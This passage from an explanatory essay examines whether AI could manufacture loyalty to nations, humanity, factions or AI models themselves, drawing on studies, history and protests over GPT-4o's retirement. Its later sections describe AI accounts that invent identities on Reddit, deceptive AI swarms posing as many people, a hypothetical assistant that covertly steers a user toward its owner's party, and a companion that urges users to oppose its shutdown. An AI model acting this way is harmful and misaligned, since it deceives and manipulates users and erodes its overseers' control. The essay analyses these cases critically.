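But Arden's tutor is easier to oppose. Parents who object all have the same grievance and the same ministry to blame, as in Hong Kong in 2012, and they may win if they can protest. A mistake also reaches every pupil at once. Waight's team notes that xAI has acknowledged that a change to Grok's software steered the chatbot towards a specific political topic. If that happened to one of Brell's tutors, nine tenths of the pupils would be unaffected, and the rest could switch.

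The 5 points are an assumption, and a generous one if the effects must last into adulthood. They also describe a feeling, which people may abandon when loyalty requires sacrifice. Arden's ministry could make that less likely if it also controlled the news, rewarded those who accepted the national identity and brought pupils from different regions together. Governments did all of these things before AI existed, and Arden's tutor would not make them easier, except perhaps bringing pupils together.

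Brell's ten tutors may also differ less than they appear to. If eight of them use the same underlying model, they may share its slant even if nobody planned it. All ten must also prepare pupils for the national exam, and the ministry could refuse to license any tutor that departs from the official history. Brell's families would then have about as much choice as French district councils had in the 1830s, when councils could choose textbooks only from a list approved in Paris.

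## Whether AI could build loyalty to humanity

The tutors in Arden and Brell promoted loyalty to a nation or a region. A tutor could also promote loyalty to humanity as a whole. Many people would find that aim more appealing, but nobody has yet created mass loyalty to a group that includes everyone.

### What loyalty to humanity would mean

Loyalty to humanity is loyalty to all people as one group, even when it goes against the interests of one's own country. A scientist may be showing this loyalty if they publish the genome of a dangerous virus against government orders because people everywhere need it.

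Moral concern for strangers requires no sense of belonging. Someone may send money to earthquake victims because they think suffering is bad, and care about suffering animals for the same reason. Support for a world government is an opinion about institutions. A nationalist might want one to prevent nuclear war, while someone devoted to humanity might oppose it because nobody could flee if it became a tyranny.

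The American philosopher Martha Nussbaum argued in *Patriotism and Cosmopolitanism* (1994) that a person's nationality is an accident of birth, and that schools should teach pupils to give their first allegiance to all human beings. She borrowed the Stoics' image of circles around each person, with the family near the centre and humanity at the edge. She thought people should keep their closer ties but try to pull the outer circles inwards. Nussbaum admitted that becoming a citizen of the world is "often a lonely business", and later defended a patriotism that leaves room for concern about other countries.

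The philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah thinks people can care about the world while staying attached to a particular home. In *Cosmopolitan Patriots* (1997), he described his father, a Ghanaian politician who loved his country and still told his children to remember that they were citizens of the world. Appiah also values the differences between people's home cultures, so an AI that taught everyone the same story about humanity would fail by his standard even if everyone believed it.

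The British political theorist David Miller holds that solidarity needs a bounded community. Welfare states require people to pay for strangers, and in *On Nationality* (1995) he argues that people accept this more readily when they share an identity with those strangers and trust them to do the same. He accepts that people have duties to foreigners but thinks their duties to fellow nationals go further. Yael Tamir, a political theorist and former Israeli education minister, argues in *Why Nationalism* (2019) that mobile elites too easily dismiss the national community that less mobile people depend on.

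Miller's argument is partly a prediction about how far solidarity can extend, and nations once looked too large for it. A Breton farmer in 1800 had little reason to pay for schools in Marseille, but France later gave that farmer's descendants schools, pensions and a vote. Humanity has no common treasury to fund such benefits, and persuasion alone cannot create one.

### Evidence that people identify with humanity

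Some people feel that they belong to humanity. In 2012 the psychologist Sam McFarland and his colleagues published a scale with nine questions about each of three groups: people in one's community, in one's country and all over the world. *Identification With All Humanity as a Moral Concept and Psychological Construct* reports that the scale measures more than an absence of prejudice. *Global social identity predicts cooperation at local, national, and global levels* (Grimalda, Buchan and Brewer, 2023) cites studies in which high scorers gave more to charity, particularly to humanitarian causes worldwide.

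However, the scale does not cleanly separate belonging from concern. *Further Examination of the Factor Structure and Validity* found that the scale's questions fall into two sets, one about things like helping, responsibility and loyalty, and the other about feeling part of the group. The first set strongly influenced the scale's links with other measures, so much of what the scale predicts may come from kindness.

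The clearest examples of self-sacrifice are the people who risked their lives to rescue Jews during the Holocaust. The political scientist Kristen Monroe found that the quality they most often shared was a sense of belonging to "one human family". But they gave their explanations long after the war, and saving strangers may have convinced some of them that all people are one family.

Grimalda and colleagues tested behaviour with small sums of money. They recruited about 200 adults in each of six countries: the United States, Italy, Russia, Argentina, South Africa and Iran. In one game each player received ten tokens, worth about 50 cents apiece, and could keep them, put them in a local fund or put them in a world fund. The researchers doubled the local fund and split it among 4 people from the same area. They tripled the world fund and split it among 12 people from three countries. A player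 who gave a token to the local fund therefore got back 2/4, or 0.5, and one who gave it to the world fund got back only 3/12, or 0.25. But if everyone made the same choice with all their tokens, each would end up with

10 × 1 = 10 tokens by keeping them

10 × 2 = 20 tokens through the local fund

10 × 3 = 30 tokens through the world fund

People who identified more strongly with the world cooperated more at the local, national and world levels. Those who identified more strongly with their nation tended to cooperate slightly less, particularly with people from their own area. Among these players, then, Nussbaum's circles do not seem to compete. *Global Social Identity and Global Cooperation*, an earlier analysis of the same experiments, found that identification with the world predicted contributions even after accounting for what players expected others to give.

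These are correlations, and trusting people may both give more and feel closer to the world. Players answered the identity questions after the games, so some may have described themselves in ways that fitted what they had just done. Those with a strong global identity also overestimated how much others would give to the world fund. Each decision involved only about five dollars.

People also feel less attached to the world than to nearer groups. *Social identity mediates the positive effect of globalization on individual cooperation* (Grimalda, Buchan and Brewer, 2018) found this across the six countries studied, though people with more international connections identified more with the world. But strong identification with a local group can extend to the whole world, as *Local Reasons to Give Globally* (Buchan, Jeong and Ward, 2017) found in South Korea and the United States, much as Appiah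 would expect.

*Social identity and cooperation co-evolve in a multilevel public goods game* describes an online experiment with 1,401 people, who cooperated less globally when they had the option of cooperating locally. Larger rewards for global cooperation restored it. Cooperating also changed how people saw their identity. An institution that rewarded global cooperation might therefore build more loyalty to humanity than a chatbot that praised such cooperation.

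### European identity and student exchanges

The European Union has tried for decades to build an identity above the nation, with a flag, an anthem and a common passport design. In its Eurobarometer surveys, the share of people who said they felt like EU citizens rose from about 62 percent in 2010 to about 74 percent in 2024. Britain's departure explains a little of this rise, because the British felt less European than most. But people can feel like EU citizens without giving anything up, and very few call themselves only European.

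The EU's Erasmus programme also pays for students to spend time at a university in another member country. Researchers disagree about whether this makes them feel more European. *Does ERASMUS Student Mobility Promote a European Identity?* (2009) surveyed students before and after their time abroad and found no increase in European identity or pride, though British students felt more attached to Europe. Theresa Kuhn suggested in *Why Educational Exchange Programmes Miss Their Mark* (2012) that exchanges cannot change university students much because most already feel European, while less educated people, who might respond strongly, seldom get the chance to go.

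Mitchell, in *Rethinking the ‘Erasmus Effect’ on European Identity*, reached a more favourable conclusion from a survey of 1,729 students at 28 universities in six countries. Among exchange students, the share who never thought of themselves as European fell from 10.4 to 4.6 percent in about six months, while among students who stayed at home it rose from 11.2 to 14.0 percent. As Kuhn argued, most of these students already felt European, but of the 149 exchange students who did not at first, 100 had begun to feel European.

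Mitchell also measured attachment to Europe on a scale from 0 to 6. Exchange students rose by 0.12 and the others fell by 0.57, which gives a difference of

0.12 + 0.57 = 0.69

More than four fifths of that difference came from the fall in attachment among students who stayed at home. There were only 261 of them, and nobody knows why their attachment fell so sharply. The students had also chosen whether to go abroad, unlike the Spanish conscripts whom a lottery sent to other regions. British students' attachment to Europe fell slightly during their exchange, which made them an exception in this study too, but in the opposite direction from the earlier one.

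Whom the students met seems to have mattered a great deal. In Mitchell's data, socialising with Europeans from third countries was linked nearly three times as strongly to growing attachment to Europe as socialising with people from the host country. Those who spent more time with students from home became less attached to Europe. LSE (2016) reports that students who mixed mainly with their hosts grew more attached to the host country but not to Europe. A German student who shares a flat with a Pole, a Greek and a Dane has more reason to think of the group as Europeans than one who spends a year among Spaniards. AI translation could help people without a common language form such friendships, and this may be a more promising use of AI than persuading them that they are European.

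It is unclear whether strong national identities hinder loyalty to humanity. In *Identity and Integration*, Teague and Johnson found that French regions where people identified more with their local community than with France were much more likely to support the European treaty of 1992. Support was also slightly higher in villages that an 1833 French law had required to build a school, even though the schools promoted France. Weakening a nation would therefore not reliably make its people feel more European, since nation-building may not always reduce their attachment to Europe.

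### What outlived the Soviet Union and Yugoslavia

The Soviet Union and Yugoslavia had much more power to shape identities than the EU has, because each controlled schools, broadcasting and an army for decades. By the 1970s, Soviet leaders claimed that a new "Soviet people" had formed. But the Soviet state gave its main ethnic groups their own republics, supported their languages and recorded every adult's ethnicity in an internal passport. These policies kept alive the identities along which the country later broke apart.

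In March 1991, about 70 percent of voters in Ukraine supported staying in a reformed Soviet Union. In December, after a failed coup in Moscow, about 92 percent voted for independence. People who would make sacrifices for a state do not usually abandon it within nine months, although the first question was worded favorably to the union and circumstances had changed by the second vote.

Russian remained a common language after the Soviet collapse, and several of the new countries still celebrate the victory over Nazi Germany. In most years since the collapse, a majority of Russians have told the Levada Center, a Moscow polling organisation, that they regret it. Their regret may come from pride in Russia's former power rather than attachment to Uzbeks and Armenians.

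In Yugoslavia's 1981 census, only 5.4 percent of people declared themselves Yugoslav, and by 1991 the share was about 3 percent. *Who Were the Yugoslavs?* (Sekulić, Massey and Hodson, 1994) found that young people, city dwellers, Communist Party members and people with parents from different ethnic groups were more likely to call themselves Yugoslav. The census probably undercounted people who felt Yugoslav, because it made them choose between that label and others such as Croat or Serb. Still, too few people put their Yugoslav identity first to prevent war.

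About 27,000 people still called themselves Yugoslav in Serbia's 2022 census. Nostalgia is much more common, but it varies by place. In a 2016 Gallup poll, 81 percent of people in Serbia said the break-up had harmed their country, compared with 10 percent in Kosovo. Both states left behind habits, friendships and memories, but little willingness to sacrifice for the identity they had promoted.

### Whether a shared identity needs an outsider

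The German legal theorist Carl Schmitt, who later joined the Nazi party, argued in *The Concept of the Political* that every political community depends on a distinction between friend and enemy. He thought humanity could not be such a community because it has no enemy on this planet. Yugoslavia's history gives this some support. Its peoples shared a fear of Soviet invasion after Tito broke with Stalin in 1948, and the country fell apart as that danger disappeared. But the Soviet Union still had a powerful rival when its own republics began to leave, so a common enemy is not enough to hold a political community together.

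The psychologist Muzafer Sherif found evidence that it may not be necessary either. In 1954 he brought 22 boys, most of them aged 11, to a summer camp at Robbers Cave in Oklahoma and divided them into two groups. Competitions for prizes soon led to insults, burned flags and raids on each other's cabins. Eating and watching films together did not help. Hostility declined when the boys had to cooperate, for example to restore the camp's water supply or get a stalled truck moving. In an earlier camp, Sherif had united rival groups by having them play against an outside team, but he warned that this method merely leads to larger conflicts.

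Sherif's staff encouraged the rivalry. The psychologist Gina Perry reports in *The Lost Boys* (2018) that the method had failed a year earlier, at a camp in 1953. The boys there would not become enemies, and they began to suspect that the adults were manipulating them. People who notice that someone is engineering their friendships or hatreds may unite against that person instead.

The common ingroup identity model, developed by the psychologists Samuel Gaertner and John Dovidio, holds that people tend to favour their own group, so those who come to see "us" and "them" as a larger "we" should extend that favour to former outsiders. Jeboda, Dovidio and Kunst (2026) tested whether AI could produce this change in *Can Conversational AI loosen Us-Versus-Them Boundaries?* They analysed five-round conversations between 658 white Americans and GPT-4o. The AI argued that Latin American immigrants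 and other Americans were one group, that immigrants could belong to two groups at once, or that the groups were separate. In a comparison group, it talked about technology.

Both conversations that stressed a shared American identity reduced how much people saw immigrants as a separate group, by about 0.3 standard deviations. But neither made people significantly more likely to see everyone as one group, to say they would donate, or to sign up for updates from organisations that help immigrants. After the "one group" conversation, people said they were somewhat more willing to take actions such as signing a petition, but this evidence is weak because the overall difference among the study's four groups was not significant.

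Many participants also misunderstood the "one group" message. Even after loosening their exclusion rules, the researchers excluded about a third of the people who heard it because those people could not say what the AI had mainly talked about. Arguing that the groups were separate had no effect, which fits the earlier evidence that AI weakens existing attitudes more easily than it strengthens them. The experiment also used a national identity, which excludes most of the world.

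In 1991, Marilynn Brewer gave a reason why humanity might inspire little loyalty. In her theory of optimal distinctiveness, people want a group that they can belong to and that also sets them apart, so they prefer groups that are neither too small nor too large. Humanity includes everyone, so belonging to it sets nobody apart. The economists' formula for identity supports the same conclusion, because it gives weight to a group's status and humanity has had no other group to compare itself with. Some people feel distinctive by calling themselves "citizens of the world", but the label would lose that appeal if everyone adopted it.

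### AI as the outsider

Capable AI could give people something to contrast themselves with. Jackson, Castelo and Gray (2020), in *Could a Rising Robot Workforce Make Humans Less Prejudiced?*, proposed that differences between people seem smaller beside the difference between people and robots. In *Why having robot co-workers might make you less prejudiced*, they compared this effect to the plot of *Independence Day*, in which an alien attack unites the people of Earth.

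They ran six studies with 3,312 people. In one, participants read an article that described robots either as increasingly taking human jobs or as a passing fad. They then said which of four kinds of people, such as immigrants and people of another religion, they would reject as neighbours. Those who had read that robots were taking jobs rejected 0.38 of the four on average, compared with 0.59 for the others.

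In another study, participants imagined distributing bonuses averaging $100 in a future community. White participants gave minority workers $4.37 less than white workers when the community contained only humans, but $1.50 less when it also contained robots. Across all six studies, thinking about robots reduced prejudice by about 0.26 standard deviations, a small effect.

The bonuses were imaginary, and Jackson and colleagues measured prejudice right after people had thought about robots. In a third study, some participants rated a humanoid robot as a possible spouse for their child, and they may have rated humans more highly only because almost anyone would seem a better match than a robot. In a fourth study, people who wrote about the growing robot workforce placed themselves in a category with more kinds of people, but were no less prejudiced overall.

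Evidence from outside the laboratory points the other way, suggesting that people who lose jobs to machines may still blame immigrants. Jackson and colleagues also found that, across 37 countries, prejudice had increased more where automation had advanced fastest over 42 years, partly because of rising unemployment. The Association for Psychological Science's *Automation Fuels Anti-Immigration Fears. Time to Rethink How We Talk About It?* traces tension over jobs between immigrants and native-born Americans to the automation of the late 1800s.

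Nobody appears to have repeated the six studies exactly. The closest later test, *Perceived Robot Threat Reduces Prosocial Tendencies* (Xu, Zhang and Yu, 2024), found that seeing robots as a threat made people less helpful. In one of its eight studies, 400 participants read articles much like Jackson's, which described robots either as taking jobs or as a fad. The threatening article lowered people's willingness to help someone outside their own circle from 4.26 to 3.76 on a seven-point scale, but did not affect their willingness to help someone within it. In another study, university students wrote letters to poor children after writing about either the dangers of robots or helpful robots. Letters from the students who had written about the dangers were about 40 percent shorter.

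Xu and colleagues suggest that robots unite people only when the robots do not seem threatening. That cannot fully explain the conflict between the findings, because Jackson's team also found less prejudice after an article about robots taking jobs. But the teams measured different things. A person can accept immigrants as neighbours and still be less willing to help a particular outsider when jobs seem scarce. Differences between American and Chinese participants may also matter. AI therefore seems unlikely to unite people just by being different from them, and losing jobs to it could well divide them.

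Even if AI united people, their idea of what they had in common might keep changing. In three experiments with 920 people, *Our tools redefine what it means to be us* found that when robots seemed more capable of acting for themselves, people considered that ability less important to being human. People might then define humanity by feelings or by having a body, and change the definition again if machines seemed to have those too.

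Using AI as the outsider also conflicts with using it as the persuader. A friendly AI tutor that spends years telling a child to stand with humanity against machines would undermine its message by being friendly. People might also start to treat those who build or depend on AI as part of the enemy, which would create a new division among humans.

### Who would want such a campaign

The United Nations is the most obvious sponsor of loyalty to humanity. Its member states agreed in 2015 that by 2030 all learners should acquire the knowledge and skills needed for "global citizenship", but the UN runs few schools and no popular chatbot. AI companies have the reach it lacks. A company with customers in every country might also prefer that people cared less about national borders, since national rules make its business harder. That commercial interest would give people a reason to distrust the company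 if it promoted loyalty to humanity.

Governments have less reason to help. A government that put loyalty to humanity above loyalty to the nation would be like a player who puts every token in the world fund. Everyone might gain if all governments did so, but each has a reason not to, especially if it fears its neighbours. A state can also praise humanity without giving up control over its citizens. China's government promotes a "community with a shared future for mankind" abroad while requiring chatbots at home to protect national unity.

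Many parents and religious groups would also resist, as German-American families and churches did when schools tried to replace their identity. Some minorities would have another reason to be suspicious. Jeboda and colleagues describe research in which members of a majority treat their own group's traits as normal for the larger group. People who heard an AI describe "human values" that sounded American might conclude that the campaign was meant to make everyone American.

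States manufactured national loyalties too, so leaving people as they are is not neutral, but that does not justify doing the same to the whole world. Voters in a democracy can replace a government whose history lessons they dislike, and people who cannot accept a national identity can sometimes emigrate. People could not vote out an AI company that speaks for humanity, or escape a global identity by moving to another country.

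Legitimacy also depends on the method. Nussbaum proposed an open argument in schools, which pupils could question and voters could reject. An AI that made the same case openly, at the request of accountable schools, would be no less legitimate. An AI that secretly slanted its answers towards world unity would be manipulating people, even if it made war less likely. The loyalty it built would also be fragile, because people who discovered the campaign might turn against both the AI and the cause, perhaps during a crisis, when their loyalty was most needed.

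## Whether AI could build loyalty to a faction, a company or an AI

A political or religious faction has several advantages over humanity as an object of loyalty. It can set its members apart, name an enemy, and give members friends, jobs and respect that it can take away if they leave. AI companies have a different advantage because people talk to their products every day, and some users have become attached to the products themselves.

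### Why a faction needs fewer people

A nation-builder has to win over most of a population, including people who dislike the message. A faction can ignore them and look for sympathisers, who were also the people most receptive to Nazi schools and radio. Response rates that are useless to a national campaign may be enough for a faction. In the American midterms, 170 to 340 of every 100,000 voters whom one campaign's chatbot texted stayed in the conversation for an hour or more. In a country of 200 million adults, the same rate would give

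200,000,000 × 0.0017 to 0.0034 = 340,000 to 680,000 people

If a faction turned a tenth of them into committed members, it would have 34,000 to 68,000 people, enough to do a great deal of harm. But an hour's chat is weak evidence that any of them would commit to a faction.

*Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* examines the most extreme loyalties of this kind, which it defines by absolute certainty, a division of humanity into a sacred "us" and an evil "them", and a willingness to use any means, including violence. By its count, fanaticism was a major cause of eight of the ten worst atrocities since 1800. Fanatical movements inspire fervent followers but struggle to build broad coalitions, which supports the idea that narrow loyalties are easier to create. However, a list of atrocities includes only movements that became powerful, so it can't show how many others recruited almost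 nobody and disappeared.

Sympathisers are easy to find. In a survey of 1,084 people, 11 to 14 percent of respondents in the United States, Britain and Pakistan consistently favoured creating a hell where evil people would suffer forever, as did 19 to 25 percent in China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey. These answers required no sacrifice, however. Many followers of fanatical movements are ordinary people looking for meaning and certainty, while others conform to the group or hope to profit. Once they join, members compete to prove their loyalty and punish dissent, so much of the change from sympathiser to fanatic seems to happen among the members themselves.

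### Ideological lock-in and closed groups

Around 2020, when chatbots were still poor conversation partners, some researchers concerned about AI risk began to argue that persuasion tools would change how ideologies compete. They expected believers to use the tools on themselves. A churchgoer might talk to a chatbot every day to strengthen her faith, or a party activist might use one to resolve his doubts. Each ideology would then lose fewer members and pass on its ideas more accurately. The ideologies with the most money and records of their members' conversations could build the best tools, so a few large ones might crowd out the rest. Alternatively, the number of ideologies might stay the same while each became harder to leave.

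The tools would not have to be very powerful, because small advantages can accumulate. Suppose two movements start with equal membership, and AI helps one of them grow 10 percent more than the other in each round of recruitment. After 20 rounds, the ratio of their sizes would be

1.1^20 ≈ 6.7

In practice, the larger movement would start to run out of sympathetic people, so the gap would probably be smaller.

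In a 2021 version of the argument, time spent together mattered more. Friends and spouses probably influence people far more than advertisements do, but no campaign can give every voter a friend. AI companions, assistants and tutors could provide that kind of personal attention at little cost. Parents who feared that a rival group's AI would win over their children might let them use only an AI that reflected the family's beliefs. If their opponents did the same, society could split into closed groups that never heard one another's arguments. An authoritarian government might keep everyone in a single closed group. Views could also harden somewhat without any propagandist, because a company that trained its assistant to win users' approval might end up with one that told everybody they were right.

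Most people who made these arguments expected gradual change and considered other dangers from AI more serious. Parents have reacted this way before, as German-Americans did when states banned their language from schools. There is less evidence that AI can make believers more certain. GPT-4 lowered people's confidence in their political views but did not measurably raise it. AI may find it easier to strengthen the beliefs of someone who wants to become more devout than those of a volunteer in an experiment, but that person may already have found a congregation that does this well.

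### McKenna's middle position

In *Sophistry on Steroids?*, the philosopher Robin McKenna argues that AI persuades roughly as well as people do and may never do much better, because people are good at looking for signs that a speaker is untrustworthy. McKenna rejects both the view that AI will be irresistibly persuasive and the view that it will change little. Part of McKenna's argument is now out of date, since AI clearly out-persuaded elite debaters in typed conversation in the 2026 contest. *The Epistemic Costs of Super-Persuasive AI* predicts that AI will become far more persuasive than people within our lifetimes.

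McKenna's main worry would remain even if AI were no better than a human at winning an argument. Public debate works well when people can hear a fair sample of the arguments on each side. People need time to think of arguments and get them published, while the owner of a powerful model can produce huge numbers of them in minutes. Only a few companies can build such models, so those companies could decide which arguments most people hear, which would be dangerous even if every argument were honest.

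If a few companies supplied everyone's arguments, however, people might become more alike instead of splitting into factions. Fragmentation is more likely if each faction has its own AI, and downloadable models have made it much easier for factions to have one than McKenna suggests. McKenna also expects persuasive AI to provoke suspicion whenever it serves a disputed cause. If a health ministry used chatbots to promote a vaccine, for example, sceptics might start campaigning against the chatbots. Such suspicion would make it harder for a faction's AI to win over opponents, but would do little to stop it from reaching sympathisers.

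### Whether rival persuaders cancel out

If every party has a persuasive AI, their efforts may offset one another where people hear several sides. But the groups may grow further apart if each hears only its own side, as in Brell.

Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, doubt that well-meaning AI can cancel out hostile AI. Outrage and fear often spread further online than civil argument, and honest groups would refuse to impersonate people or exploit their emotions. A rival faction may be willing to do both. Two dishonest factions could offset each other's gains in membership and still leave everyone believing more falsehoods.

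Attention is another limit, because AI makes propaganda cheaper to produce but does not give people more time to read it. During the 2016 American election, Russia's Internet Research Agency used human-run accounts to spread propaganda on Twitter. Schroeder and colleagues report that 1 percent of users saw 70 percent of this material, and that it had no detectable effect on opinions or turnout.

People also tend to join groups through other people. Turkish Islamist parties gained votes where young men met to talk about politics, and Rwandan militias recruited in neighbouring villages. An AI that admits to being an AI cannot offer membership in quite this way, though one that pretends to be a crowd of people might.

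### AI swarms

Schroeder and colleagues use the term "AI swarm" for a set of AI-controlled accounts that have lasting identities and memories, pursue a shared goal, adapt to people's reactions and need little human oversight. Older networks of fake accounts tended to repeat themselves, which made them easier to detect. The accounts in a swarm could each write differently and spend months in a gardening group or a veterans' forum before expressing the same political view, and readers would think that many independent people held it.

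A swarm could therefore provide apparent proof that others have already joined, which a private conversation lacks. Suppose again that each of a hundred men would join a militia if he expected fifty others to do so. A swarm tells every man that fifty have joined. If all hundred believe it, all hundred turn up, and the lie has created a real militia. If only thirty believe it, they will discover when they meet that they are too few, go home, and be harder to fool next time.

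The Reddit experiment on r/ChangeMyView shows how AI accounts can behave in a real community. From November 2024 to March 2025, the Zurich researchers' system wrote sixteen possible replies to each post it answered, and an AI judge chose which one to publish. For some replies, the system first inferred the user's age, gender, ethnicity and politics from earlier posts. Reddit later banned the accounts and let the forum's moderators release the comments.

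Jaidka and Ahmed (2026), in *How Far Did They Go?*, analysed 1,532 of these comments from 33 accounts. About 43 percent invented an identity for the writer, such as a profession or a history of trauma, and nearly 65 percent appealed to personal experience, which the AI did not have. The comments also cited outside sources more than human replies on the forum did.

Users on the forum award a "delta" to someone who changes their view, even slightly. Publicly reported totals ranged from 6 to 12 per account. If all 33 accounts fell within that range, they earned

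33 × 6 to 12 = 198 to 396 deltas

This is about one delta for every four to eight comments, a high rate even for this forum. But deltas do not measure whether a change lasted, and the AI was not trying to get anyone to join a group. The experiment also did not test a swarm's main tactic, which is to have several AI accounts pretend to agree. Hardly anyone saw that happen, because the 1,532 comments appeared in 1,515 different discussions.

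### What real AI influence campaigns have achieved

In September 2026, the New York Times investigation *Iran and China Create First-of-Their-Kind Autonomous A.I. Influence Campaigns* (Frenkel, Tan and Volz, 2026) described crude influence campaigns by Iran, China and groups in Israel. According to American officials and security researchers, hundreds of AI agents opened fake accounts, coordinated their messages and posted about politics with little human involvement.

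A month later, Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms*, still saw no clear evidence of fully autonomous swarms operating at scale. This is compatible with the Times investigation, because agents can open accounts and post by themselves without keeping lasting identities or adapting to replies. The researchers expect people and AI to work together before swarms become fully autonomous, with people contributing local knowledge and credibility and AI writing and translating large numbers of messages. Such a campaign would still need local allies like those who helped earlier nation-builders.

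Other evidence mostly shows that campaigns exist. Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* (2025) reports on leaked documents suggesting that GoLaxy, a Chinese company, was using AI to build influence operations in Taiwan and Hong Kong. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* describes a Russian and an Iranian operation that worked through fake journalists and a think tank. Grimme (2026), in *Tracing artificial campaigns in social media streams*, finds growing amounts of AI-written and coordinated material in posts about the 2024 American election. But it is unclear whether such campaigns influence public opinion, as DiResta (2026) cautions in *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, and there is even less reason to think they have created loyalty.

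A swarm's influence could spread beyond the people who read its posts. Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues cite an estimate that only about 36 percent of people in Africa used the internet in 2025. Radio remained the most common source of news in the 38 African countries surveyed. But many journalists, politicians and religious leaders are online. If a swarm convinced them that most people held a certain view, they might repeat that claim on the radio or from the pulpit, to listeners who would trust them more than a stranger's post. The journalists and leaders could also recognise the claim as false and not repeat it.

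### The protests over GPT-4o

People can also become attached to an AI when nobody is promoting it as a cause. OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024. It was ChatGPT's default model until August 2025, when OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 and removed most users' access to it. Users began protesting within hours under the hashtag #keep4o. One student told the company's chief executive that GPT-5 was "wearing the skin of my dead friend". OpenAI restored GPT-4o as an option within days, but retired it from ChatGPT in February 2026 despite further opposition.

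In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, Lai (2026) analysed 1,482 English-language posts from nine days of the August protests. About 27 percent expressed attachment to GPT-4o, such as seeing it as a friend or companion, and about 13 percent described practical dependence on it, such as using it for work. Some posts did both. The posts came from only 381 accounts, so they are weak evidence about the hundreds of millions of people who use chatbots. Some protesters may also have exaggerated their grief because they were writing for an audience.

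Wu (2026) collected 61,846 posts from August 2025 to March 2026 for *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*. The reasons users gave included their relationship with GPT-4o, doubts about its replacement and doubts about how OpenAI had made its decisions. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) quotes a Japanese user who "cried all morning". *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) suggests that the protests were a grief reaction rather than a rational assessment of lost abilities, but Lai's and Wu's findings suggest that they were both.

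Two longer studies of people who use chatbots for company are a poor guide to loyalty, because neither tested what people would give up for a chatbot. Wu describes one in which Marita Skjuve and colleagues followed 25 users for 12 weeks. Users generally formed relationships with the chatbot gradually, but they varied widely in how much they confided in it. In a larger trial, Cathy Fang and colleagues at MIT and OpenAI randomly assigned 981 people to different kinds of chatbot conversation for four weeks. Those who used the chatbot more each day tended to be lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it, but the researchers did not control how much people used it, so loneliness may have caused the heavy use.

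### Whether attachment to an AI is loyalty

The protests show some signs of loyalty. They continued for months, although the number of posts does not show how many individuals persisted. Protesters made real but small sacrifices, giving up time and risking ridicule. One OpenAI employee called GPT-4o insufficiently aligned and wrote, "I hope it dies soon".

Kleinig's requirement that loyal people value an association for its own sake helps distinguish loyalty from other reasons for staying with a product. Customers who think a subscription is worth the price make no sacrifice by paying for it. Others may keep using an assistant, even if they dislike the company, because it holds years of their work and would be hard to replace. Economists call this lock-in, and it is not enough to make someone loyal. A copywriter who wanted GPT-4o back because it wrote better slogans, and would drop it for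 any model that wrote even better ones, was not loyal to it. Someone who refused a more capable model because it was not the same companion came much closer to loyalty.

Some protesters may have become more loyal to one another than to the model. People who had talked to GPT-4o alone found others who missed it, and one wrote, "We are a family". Lai argues that the model's forced removal helped turn their private grievances into a collective demand for users' rights, though the data show only an association. Royce would have recognised this as a cause that binds people together, so the protesters' loyalty to one another may have been of a familiar kind, even though it formed around an AI.

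### Whether a company or government could redirect it

OpenAI could not simply transfer users' affection for GPT-4o to GPT-5, although it made both models and offered them in the same app. Many protesters turned against OpenAI instead. Lai describes similar reactions to other companies. When Replika, an app that provides AI companions, removed erotic role-play in 2023, users wrote of grief and betrayal. When a similar app called Soulmate shut down, some users tried to recreate their companions on other services. These users were attached to a particular character and were willing to take it to a competitor. A company that struggles to transfer this attachment to its own next product will probably find it even harder to transfer it to a political party.

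These changes were sudden and obvious, but a company could keep a companion's name, voice and memories while slowly changing its opinions. Users do notice some hidden changes. In September 2025 the head of ChatGPT confirmed that the system could switch models during sensitive conversations, whichever model the user had chosen, and this became part of the dispute over GPT-4o. But a change in a companion's manner is easier to notice than a change in which news stories it mentions.

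A company could also exploit people's attachment to its AI without making them loyal to the company itself. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* cites a researcher's warning that people who become attached to a model may actively oppose its retirement. A companion could tell its users that a proposed law would shut it down and ask them to write to their representatives. Users might write even if they disliked the company. A government that controlled a popular companion could do the same, but citizens might defend the companion without feeling any attachment to the state.

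### An assistant that begins to favour its owner's party

Marta, a hypothetical user, has had the same AI assistant for six years. It helped her through a divorce, and it manages her calendar and summarises the news each morning. The owner of the company that provides it now wants her to support the Harbour Party, which she has no strong feelings about.

The owner could have the assistant argue for the party whenever politics comes up. In the eight-week covert experiment, this method moved support by about 1 percentage point, if at all. Marta's trust might make the effect larger, but might also make her angrier if she found out. If the assistant has 40 million users, a gain of 1 point would mean 400,000 more supporters. Let p be the chance that the scheme becomes public before the election, and L the number of points of support the party would then lose among users. The expected change in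 support is

(1 − p) × 1 − p × L

If p is 0.3 and L is 3, this comes to 0.7 − 0.9, a loss of 0.2 points. If p is 0.1, it is 0.9 − 0.3, a gain of 0.6. The numbers are invented, but they show that the owner's decision would depend heavily on the chance of getting caught. Exposure after the election would come too late to change the result.

The owner has less obvious options. The assistant could leave the Harbour Party's scandals out of the morning summary, or remind only the party's likely supporters to vote. Either tactic might decide a close election, but Marta would feel no more loyal to the party than before. If a rival party proposed breaking up the company, the assistant could warn Marta that she might lose it. She might then vote for the Harbour Party to protect the assistant, and stop once the danger had passed.

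To make Marta loyal to the Harbour Party, the assistant would probably do better to introduce her to its members. Its records show that she has been lonely since her divorce and is free on Thursday evenings. It suggests a walking group that party members run, without mentioning the party. She makes friends there, starts delivering leaflets with them, and keeps helping after the party loses badly. By then she is loyal, and she might remain so even if she stopped using the assistant. If she learned how it began, she might wonder whether her new friends had known about the plan. But the plan would work only if the party had members whose company she enjoyed.

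## Safeguards against manufactured loyalty

Marta's assistant could steer her because only the company knew its instructions. Nation-builders seldom had that much secrecy. Parents could read the textbooks, priests could hear what children repeated, and governments that wanted more control usually had to pass laws that people could challenge in court.

### Families, churches and courts

Families and churches gave children a second account of who they were, and among German-Americans that account often prevailed over the state's. Private schools let parents have it taught throughout the school day. Federalism limited what a national government could do. American states and school districts decide what schools teach, and the 1979 law that created the federal Department of Education bars the department from controlling the curriculum. But each state can impose an identity on its own pupils, and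 the bans on German were state laws.

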